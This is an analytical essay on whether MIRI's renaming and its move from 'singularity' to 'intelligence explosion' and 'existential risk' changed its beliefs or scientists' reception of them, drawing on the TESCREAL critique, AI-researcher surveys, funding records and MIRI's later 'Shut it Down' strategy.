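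Gebru and Torres trace the TESCREAL bundle of ideologies back to eugenics through transhumanism. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk listed "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people will have more children than clever ones, among the risks. Torres also reports that in the 1990s Bostrom sent the Extropian mailing list an email claiming that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He has apologised for a racial slur in it but, according to Torres, did not withdraw the claim. This history is evidence against the view that "existential risk" began as a neutral term. It has little bearing on whether a machine could improve itself, since I. J. Good's 1965 argument does not depend on any claim about human heredity.

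Their complaint about current vocabulary is aimed more at companies than at charities. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, accuses the movement to build AGI of using the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability for the harm its systems do. FLI's phrase "beneficial AI" could be used the same way, but nothing suggests that FLI chose it for that purpose.

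### A religion for atheists

Torres calls the bundle "essentially, a 'religion' for atheists". Its believers expect to make heaven themselves through technology. Those who die too soon can have their bodies frozen in the hope of being revived. AGI takes the place of God, and becomes a demon (Elon Musk's word) if it turns against its makers. Jaron Lanier had already compared the argument over Bostrom's book to religion in 2015.

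People inside the movement knew that the singularity idea could sound religious. On the *Facing the Intelligence Explosion discussion page*, where LessWrong readers commented on Muehlhauser's ebook, one called "it's like a religion" the most common criticism of the idea. Another worried that people would take the preface to mean "I used to have traditional religion. Now I have Singularitarianism!"

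Muehlhauser had been an evangelical Christian and then a popular atheist blogger. In "My Own Story", the first chapter of *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, he imagines a critic saying that he grew up expecting the world to end with the arrival of a super-powerful being, lost his faith, and needed a new epic purpose. He first answers that this is "psychologizing" and does not affect the evidence. But he concedes that parts of it are true, and that facts about his psychology give readers some evidence about how far to trust him.

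A man's need for a grand purpose seems a good reason to check his argument more carefully, but it doesn't show whether the argument is right. The religious comparison is about the story, in which a sudden break in history leads to either paradise or destruction and a few people understand what is coming. Changing the vocabulary doesn't change that story, which is why Lanier could make the comparison about a book whose author had renounced the word "singularity". But warnings about nuclear war in the 1980s told much of the same story about missiles that existed, so a story like this can describe a real danger.

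### What the texts claim

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) gave the Singularity Institute's case before it changed its name. MIRI published two longer statements in 2013. Muehlhauser's *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* was for general readers and reused chapters from 2011 and 2012. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* was for researchers. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. The table compares the four works on four claims. For *Superintelligence*, it relies partly on a long 2015 review by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who disagreed with much of the book.

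| Claim | Singularity Institute, 2010 | MIRI, 2013 | *Superintelligence*, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines will improve themselves | Good's idea: machines that make themselves smarter will find still more improvements | Muehlhauser: AI leads to an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky: how far the process goes is an open question | A very likely route to superintelligence |
| The result will far exceed human ability | Yes, and quickly | Yes, if the process takes off | Yes, probably within years of human-level AI |
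| It is dangerous by default | There is a risk of catastrophe | Muehlhauser: disastrous by default. Yudkowsky: it depends on the machine's goals | Very likely terrible unless its makers meet exacting conditions |
| When it will come | No date in the abstract | Muehlhauser: this century. Yudkowsky: probably unknowable | Relies on surveys, in which most experts expected human-level AI this century |

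The texts barely differ on the first three claims. If anything, the warning became firmer after the Institute dropped the word "singularity". In *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, from *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser compares humanity to a boulder on a mountain peak that must soon roll down one side or another. He thinks an intelligence explosion will "by default" remake the world to serve accidentally disastrous goals, because nobody knows how to give an AI benevolent ones.

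Only the claim about timing varies much. Muehlhauser expected machines to surpass people this century if scientific progress continued. Yudkowsky, writing for the same organisation in the same year, listed the date among the things that people would like to know but probably can't. The later *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* said only that AI would "eventually" exceed human reasoning if progress continued unabated. Bostrom thought the danger deserved attention even if there was only a 1% chance that human-level AI was near.

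Goertzel gives the charge its best support from inside the field. He headed one section of his review "Scratch the surface of Bostrom, find Yudkowsky", and wrote that Yudkowsky had already put forward all of the book's big ideas. By his account, the two differed mainly in presentation. Yudkowsky wrote for young enthusiasts who liked feeling part of an exclusive club, and Bostrom for "the sober, buttoned-down grown-up world". Goertzel admitted that this was slightly unfair to Bostrom, who had added many detailed ideas of his own. He valued Bostrom's careful version and did not mean the comparison as an accusation.

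His own comparison also shows that a careful version of the argument did not need a new word. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers published "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, a rigorous analysis of arguments that Vinge and Kurzweil had made informally. Chalmers showed, for example, that the vagueness of "intelligence" is no objection to them, because intelligence can be a jumble of abilities provided that some of the important ones keep rising as technology improves. The paper kept the word "singularity", so Bostrom's rigour did not depend on his new vocabulary.

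MIRI kept its mission when it changed its name. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIRI's web version of the 2010 summary, still gives the aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. It also still lists the organisation's activities as "research, education, and conferences", although MIRI had sold its conference and cut its outreach to focus on mathematics. MIRI apparently changed only the name on the page. An organisation that only wanted to look different would have rewritten the description and carried on with the same work.

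### The beliefs had changed earlier

The beliefs did change, but about ten years before the name did. Goertzel quotes the opening of "Staring into the Singularity", an essay that Yudkowsky first wrote in 1996 and has since partly repudiated. It starts from the rule that computing speed doubles every two years. Yudkowsky reasoned that once AIs do the research, each doubling will take two years of their own time, and they will think twice as fast after each one. The first doubling therefore takes two calendar years, the next takes one, then six months, then three, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so in theory speed becomes infinite four years after machines match people. Using estimates for the brain, Yudkowsky got the year 2021, and added that he would personally "like to do it sooner".

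This describes smooth hardware growth feeding a runaway process, followed by a quotation from Vinge about the point where prediction fails. By 2010 the Institute's summary no longer included the date, the eagerness or the reliance on hardware growth. The Institute's beliefs changed while it was still called the Singularity Institute, and the later change of name did not reflect a further change in beliefs. Goertzel, who knew Yudkowsky in those early years, remembered him as more excited than frightened.

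### One book, two titles

Muehlhauser's ebook is the clearest case of one term replacing another. When he renamed *Facing the Singularity* as *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* in 2013, he did not update every page, so both versions of the book's opening survive.

The first chapter, from 2011, says that machines will surpass human intelligence this century, calls this event "the 'Singularity'", and describes it as the most important in our history. Muehlhauser adds that famous people from Alan Turing to Stephen Hawking have warned about it, and that the warning does not depend on "Ray Kurzweil's particular vision of an 'accelerating change' Singularity". The front page of *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* has the same sentences with "intelligence explosion" in place of "Singularity", but without the remark about Kurzweil.

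When Muehlhauser used the word "singularity", he had to start by telling readers what he did not mean. The switch to "intelligence explosion" was a small gain because that term does not make readers think of Kurzweil's curves, so he no longer needed the disclaimer.

Replacing "Singularity" with "intelligence explosion" also introduced a mistake. The opening sentence describes machines surpassing human ability, which "Singularity" was vague enough to cover. But machines could surpass people without an intelligence explosion, as Yudkowsky explained in his report of the same year. Muehlhauser seems to have swapped the terms without rethinking the sentence, as one would expect if only the words had changed.

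Other changes to the opening had nothing to do with the label. An earlier wording, still on the discussion page, said that "the human era will be over", much as Vinge had. One reader objected that a good outcome might be the start of a humane era, and the phrase is not in the current version. Another asked whether the event would matter more than the origin of life, and Muehlhauser replaced "Earth's history" with "our history". He also strengthened the claim that handling the event wisely "may be" the most important thing people can do, changing "may be" to "will be".

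Muehlhauser's book also used the new term before he changed its title. He had written a chapter called "Intelligence Explosion" under the old title, and he reused that heading in the new one. He kept his final chapter, "Engineering Utopia", whose title would have suited Kurzweil.

One reader objected to the new title on the discussion page. The reader argued that the book was emotional, with a personal journey and a utopian ending, but that "intelligence explosion" had no emotional appeal. "Intelligence" sounded serious enough for a research institute but geeky to most people, and "explosion" sounded bad. Science fiction, Kurzweil and the Institute itself had spent decades building hype around "Singularity", and the reader thought this book could have supplied the missing foundation. The reader saw the renaming as part of MIRI's "political" effort to distance itself from the hype and predicted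 that the old title would sell more copies, but did not suggest that the contents had changed.

### Does a narrower term answer the charge?

MIRI's best reply is that the term "intelligence explosion" leaves out claims its researchers did not make. Yudkowsky warned in a 2013 report that an intelligence explosion is "not the same thesis" as general economic or technological acceleration, which people by then often called a singularity. His example is Robin Hanson's model of an economy that runs on software copies of human brains. Hanson calculated that such an economy might double every few months, but his model includes no mind smarter than a human's.

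Yudkowsky then separates three outcomes, using the multiplier *k* from his chain-reaction comparison. If *k* is below 1, the process fizzles. He imagines an AI whose performance grows only with the logarithm of the work it puts in, so that a million units of work gain it about 13.8 units, and reinvesting those adds only about 0.00001 more. Researchers might then build machines as able as John von Neumann and find them not worth the cost. If *k* is slightly above 1, growth speeds up gradually and people have some chance to react, a view he attributes to Hanson. An intelligence explosion follows only if *k* is well above 1 and the machine can reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for new factories.

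"Singularity" could mean either of the last two outcomes, while "intelligence explosion" means only one, so a critic can say exactly which step to reject. Yudkowsky presents the size of *k* as an open problem for others to work on. He adds that an explosion would not be "necessarily a bad thing, nor inevitably a good one", since that depends on the machine's goals. The narrower term also makes the distinction MIRI wanted for readers who had taken the Institute for a branch of Kurzweil's following, as Horgan did in 2008.

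But the Institute was partly responsible for the confusion. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that later authors had called Good's intelligence explosion "the Singularity", and cited Kurzweil and Vinge as examples. By the distinctions Yudkowsky had drawn in 2007, this was wrong, because Kurzweil's main idea was accelerating change and Vinge's was the event horizon. In 1996 Yudkowsky had also made the claims that the narrower term excludes. MIRI's reply is accurate about its position in 2013 but less accurate about its past.

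A narrower term does not answer Gebru and Torres's criticism either. They object to what people in these movements want from superintelligence, whereas "intelligence explosion" only describes a mechanism. Muehlhauser kept his own hopes for superintelligence when he changed the title. In *The AI Problem, with Solutions* he tells readers not to lose sight of the opportunity, and gives curing cancer and stabilising the economy as examples of problems that greater intelligence could solve.

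The charge that beliefs did not change is largely correct for MIRI, which believed the same things about machines in 2013 as in 2010. Bostrom argued for much the same in 2014. The charge of concealment is weak, because Muehlhauser kept "Singularity" in his first chapter, and MIRI says in its summary that other authors use the word for the event it wants to make safe. Among these organisations, the best example of soothing language that left out what its organisers feared is the open letter of 2015, but FLI, which published it, had no old name to distance itself from.

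## Did the new words win scientists over?

If MIRI believed much the same things in 2013 as in 2010, its new vocabulary could at most get those beliefs a better hearing. Muehlhauser's story of the AI researcher who saw the word "singularity" and read no further suggests a way to test whether it did. Someone could give two randomly chosen groups of AI researchers the same short argument about AI risk, with "the singularity" in one version and "superintelligence" or "existential risk" in the other, and see which group took it more seriously. None of the large surveys of AI researchers since 2012 includes that comparison. A smaller study may have tried it, but the belief that the word drove scientists away rests mostly on anecdotes and on the scorn some scientists expressed in print.

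The available evidence is a series of opinion surveys, which include a few experiments with other wordings, and a record of who gave money to whom. This evidence can't isolate the effect of one word, but it can show whether there was a change that the word might explain.

### What AI researchers answered

The earliest of these surveys coincided with the Institute's change of name. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe a questionnaire they sent to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. They tried to avoid terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which would have linked the questions with particular groups or opinions, and coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They were less careful in the covering letter, where they mentioned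 that the answers would go into a book called *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*.

Of about 549 people, 170 replied, and 115 of those had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted. Respondents had to assume that such machines will exist one day and divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, they gave the worst outcome 18%. People from the conferences on general AI gave it 24%, while the 29 who replied from the hundred most-cited authors in AI gave it only 8%. Although the sample is small, that last figure is the best guide to the profession's views.

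The neutral wording didn't satisfy everyone. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a veteran critic of AI, refused to take part and wrote that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided". He was objecting to the idea itself, so no choice of words could have satisfied him.

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has run the main series of surveys since then. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Grace's group asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, a higher bar than Müller and Bostrom had set. The group repeated the questions six years later for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey,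 which the group extended to six publication venues. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Baobao Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers a separate survey from 2019 with somewhat different questions.

| Survey | Replies | Wording of the worst outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors only | 29 of 100 | "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" | – | 8% |
| 2016, Grace and colleagues | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | "Extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 5% | 9% |
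| 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* | 524 of 2,652 (20%) | Similar | 2% | – |
| 2022, AI Impacts | 738 (17%) | As in 2016 | 5% | 14% |
| 2023, Grace and colleagues | 2,778 (15%) | As in 2016 | 5% | 9% |

The averages for 2013, 2016 and 2023 are almost the same. The 2013 and 2016 figures come from different groups and use different definitions, so that comparison is rough, but there is no sign here that AI researchers became more worried while the vocabulary was changing.

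A median of 5% can also give a false impression of agreement. In 2022 a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%, while 48% put it at 10% or more. The share who put it at 10% or more fell to 38% in 2023.

In 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts also asked some respondents more directly about the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is close to Bostrom's definition of existential risk without his term. The median answer was 5% in both years and the mean about 16%. Grace wrote in *FAQ* in October 2025 that results from a 2024 round were "coming soon", but the 2023 answers still seem to be the newest in the series. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) compares them with the answers of 241 AI models to the same question.

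Two other results bear on the Institute's arguments. The share of respondents who thought society should give more priority to AI safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022. The surveys also described Good's feedback loop without naming it. In this scenario, AI systems do nearly all research, progress speeds up, and within five years technology advances more than ten times faster. In 2016, 51% thought this argument had at least an even chance of being broadly right, and in 2022 the figure was 54%.

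The contrast with the AAAI panel of 2008–09, which doubted an "intelligence explosion" by name, doesn't show that researchers accept the idea when nobody labels it. The panel was small, and the 2016 respondents were also cautious about the strong version. Their median estimate was only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of matching them.

### Who is answering

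Critics of these surveys suspect that worried researchers are more likely to reply. Grace responds that the 2023 invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, that respondents were paid, and that 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Her best evidence is that people who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment. Enthusiasts for the subject therefore did not produce that figure.

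This evidence also counts against anyone's vocabulary having persuaded the respondents. People who had hardly considered the question gave the same answer as everyone else, which suggests that the answer was a quick guess. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also supports this ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe). It concludes that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, though only about a tenth of the 1,090 people contacted replied.

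The 2023 survey's median of 5% depends more on the people who did not reply than Grace acknowledges. She mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of them stayed away because of their opinions, but she doubts the figure and thinks it would make little difference anyway. About 17,000 people ignored the survey, so 10% would be 1,700. If all 1,700 would have answered 0%, the median of the enlarged group would drop to what is now the 19th percentile. That could be 0%, since everyone up to the 25th percentile answered 0% in the 2022 survey. The assumption is extreme, because someone can dislike a questionnaire and still see some danger.

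For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 people who had posted AI papers online. These social scientists at University College London think that asking researchers for probabilities hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of describing a concern. In the summer of 2024 they instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. A further 4% named alignment and control, which MIRI would count as the same problem as existential risk.

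The two camps also disagree about whose survey is better. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for theirs, and Grace puts it at 4%. Both figures are based on 99,516 invitations, but the higher one counts all 7,595 people who began the survey, and the lower one counts only the responses that O'Donovan and colleagues kept. Grace's own survey had a higher response rate, 15%.

The findings conflict less than the quarrel over them suggests. Someone can put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is the likelier harm. In Grace's own 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. So most AI researchers grant that there is some chance of disaster, but few spend much time worrying about it. They have conceded a significant point to the Singularity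 Institute but are still far from agreeing with it.

### Experiments with wording

AI Impacts has often given random groups different versions of a question, and the wording can shift their forecasts by decades. In 2023 some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better than people, and others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, though the two mean nearly the same thing.

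Wording also affects estimates of danger. Respondents gave a median 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances", but 10% from human "inability to control" advanced AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more probable. AI Impacts suggested that the gap could be due to chance or to a more specific story being easier to believe. Chance looks less likely because the gap appeared in both years.

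The format of the answer has a much larger effect. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment on the odds of human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others saw the odds of rare events, such as a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues discuss the same research in their 2023 survey and point out that the respondents were college graduates, and that AI researchers, who are used to numbers, might be less affected by the format. Even so, a researcher who answers "5%" may mean little more than that extinction is unlikely but possible.

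The 2023 survey came closest to testing whether more respectable vocabulary changes scientists' views. Its definition of AI safety research included research on long-term existential risks as an example. Some respondents also saw an example about finding and reducing bias in AI models, a concern that many critics of existential risk share. The extra example made no detectable difference to how much priority they thought safety research deserved. But it was only one added line, and everyone saw the mention of existential risk, so the result doesn't show what would have happened if the heading had been "research on a safe singularity".

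These experiments all measure the responses of people who had agreed to read a questionnaire, but Muehlhauser was worried about people who never got that far. The only finding relevant to his worry is Grace's report that invitations with different logos and affiliations drew similar response rates, and people can fill in a paid questionnaire without committing to anything further.

### Money

MIRI's income grew after the change of name. According to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024), MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, ten to fourteen times the Singularity Institute's 2009 budget without adjusting for inflation. It has not run a formal fundraiser since 2019 because it received large donations in 2020 and 2021.

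One of the main donors was Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped to lead. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations about its research, and in 2017 it awarded $3.75 million over three years. It said it made the second grant partly because an outside machine-learning expert had very favourably reviewed a MIRI paper on how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The November 2012 workshop had begun this line of work.

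The new name is very unlikely to have influenced Karnofsky, who had criticised the organisation in 2012 and knew that it had become MIRI. His change of mind is better evidence that the turn to mathematics was persuasive than that the new vocabulary was. The two are hard to separate, though, because selling the Summit and the old name helped to pay for the mathematics.

The other groups' funding also makes the name look less important. Open Philanthropy also gave millions to FHI, which had never had "singularity" in its name, and CSER and FLI, both new, raised money in the same years. If dropping the word had made the difference, MIRI should have gained something the others didn't, and no such advantage is visible. This comparison is only suggestive, because the four organisations had different sizes and purposes and one donor gave much of the money.

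### Other reasons for the change

Several things besides vocabulary could explain why AI risk gained attention, and most of them happened in the three years between Müller and Bostrom's survey and Grace's first. Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek published a warning in *The Independent* on 1 May 2014. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer. FLI's open letter and Elon Musk's donation for research followed in January 2015. AI was also improving fast. The blog Slate Star Codex noted in 2017 that deep learning had taken off between the two surveys and that DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten human champions at Go. AlphaGo's most famous win came in March 2016, seven weeks before Grace and colleagues began collecting answers.

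The two measurements barely differ, and even a clear change between them would not show which of half a dozen events caused it. The order of events doesn't help much either, because the explanations overlap and each event made the next one easier. Tegmark signed the article with Hawking and Russell in the month he launched FLI, and Russell then helped bring AI researchers to Puerto Rico. Bostrom was an Oxford philosopher, so nobody can separate his book's reception from his university affiliation.

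Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became popular, AI researchers came to expect human-level machines sooner. The date by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. If progress in AI had convinced them of the risk, their fears should have grown, but their average estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. Progress may instead have affected what they wanted done. Support for more safety research rose by twenty percentage points between 2016 and 2022, when researchers increasingly had working systems whose failures they could study. The change of name is a poor explanation for that rise, which began at least three years after MIRI gave up its old name.

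The best argument that the new vocabulary worked is that it influenced a few dozen people, too few to change survey averages much. Tegmark thought leading researchers would stay away from his Puerto Rico conference unless it had a mild title. If he was right, mild wording helped gather the endorsements that made the subject respectable. This is plausible, but the only evidence is Tegmark's own judgement. Even then, the credit would go to "opportunities and challenges" and "beneficial", which nobody at MIRI had chosen.

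### Scorn for the new words

By the time the 2023 survey appeared, "existential risk" had critics of its own. Thomas Dietterich, who had endorsed "robust and beneficial" AI by signing FLI's 2015 letter as president of AAAI, declined to take part in the survey. He told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the survey's questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". "Doomer" is a mocking name for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. He had a point, because some of the questions told respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build high-level machine intelligence, which not every researcher accepts.

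Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it. He called its talk of extinction "baseless speculation" because it did not specify how extinction would happen, and he thought such ideas distracted from urgent problems. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruists. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies that movement's campaigns on AI, said its reputation was deteriorating. Grace replied that the survey should not crowd out other questions, but that it mattered whether AI researchers saw an existential risk.

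These objections resemble the ones that scientists had made to "the singularity". Although Kurzweil's critics laughed at his hopes and Grace's critics dislike her fears, both groups objected to speculation about machines that did not exist, and to the people the speculators associated with. "Existential risk" had been an obscure philosophical term for two decades, and it attracted similar mockery once it was in the headlines. That suggests much of the stigma comes from the claim and the people known for making it, and will attach to any label that becomes famous.

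Press coverage of the surveys supports this. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2023. AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI* records that most coverage of the first survey described the figure as low. According to Scientific American, the headlines in January 2024 were variations on AI having a 5% chance of wiping out humanity. The question was worded the same way in both surveys, but ChatGPT, the warnings of 2023 and the arguments over them had changed how journalists interpreted the figure.

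Many AI researchers were also sceptical of the public's fears. In the 2023 survey, 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. In the UCL survey, 5% named hype as their greatest worry, more than named existential risk. One respondent complained of people who see AI as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie".

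A milder term can get more agreement, partly because it covers more outcomes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate the chance of "catastrophic" harm within five years if nobody takes further precautions. The experts put it at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 kinds of risk, and at about 21% for AI with dangerous capabilities. The survey counted harm as catastrophic if it caused either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. A costly enough cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone, so these estimates are weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

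### MIRI goes back to the public

In 2013 MIRI left most public explanation of AI risk to Oxford and Cambridge. For nearly a decade from 2014, Rob Bensinger did most of its communications work. MIRI began 2024 with a communications team of two and made expanding it a major goal for the year.

The reversal began with a change of strategy in 2023. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. He thought it very unlikely that researchers would solve the alignment problem in time to prevent human extinction. He also thought ChatGPT and other events of 2023 had made people, including policymakers, much more willing to discuss the danger. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

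MIRI followed this with a communications strategy whose stated objective was "Shut it Down". MIRI believed that nothing short of a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development would be enough. It argued against asking for less in the hope of getting something, because policymakers work by compromise and would negotiate a modest request down even further.

As part of the plan, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. Unlike the general name that MIRI chose in 2013, the title states the organisation's central claim, in six words that need no definition.

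MIRI's explanation for the change stops short of admitting that careful wording had been a mistake. Bourgon gave two reasons, that time was short and that the public had become willing to listen. Both concern circumstances, and neither implies that the same bluntness would have worked in 2013. MIRI had also used little soft language before the change, since "intelligence explosion" was no gentler than "singularity". In 2013 it gave up trying to reach the public, and that was the decision it reversed. Its argument against compromise applies better to FLI's mild letter of 2015, and FLI itself had abandoned that approach by 2025.

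When MIRI returned to addressing the public, its documents from 2024 used "smarter-than-human AI" instead of "the singularity". The newer term describes what MIRI fears without implying a theory about accelerating progress or a limit to prediction. It was also easier for MIRI to be blunt, because it had not needed to hold a fundraiser for five years and no longer expected mathematicians to avert the danger, so it had less to lose from scientists' disapproval.

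It is too early to say what scientists made of the new approach. A month after the book came out, Karanam responded to it in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* by citing the 3% in the UCL survey, which she had helped to conduct. But the UCL team ran the survey in the summer of 2024, more than a year before the book came out, so the results cannot show whether the book persuaded or repelled anyone.

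Some researchers inside the field now talk about extinction just as plainly. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of their public estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These are a few people, mostly AI safety specialists, and their estimates are far above the median in any of Grace's surveys.
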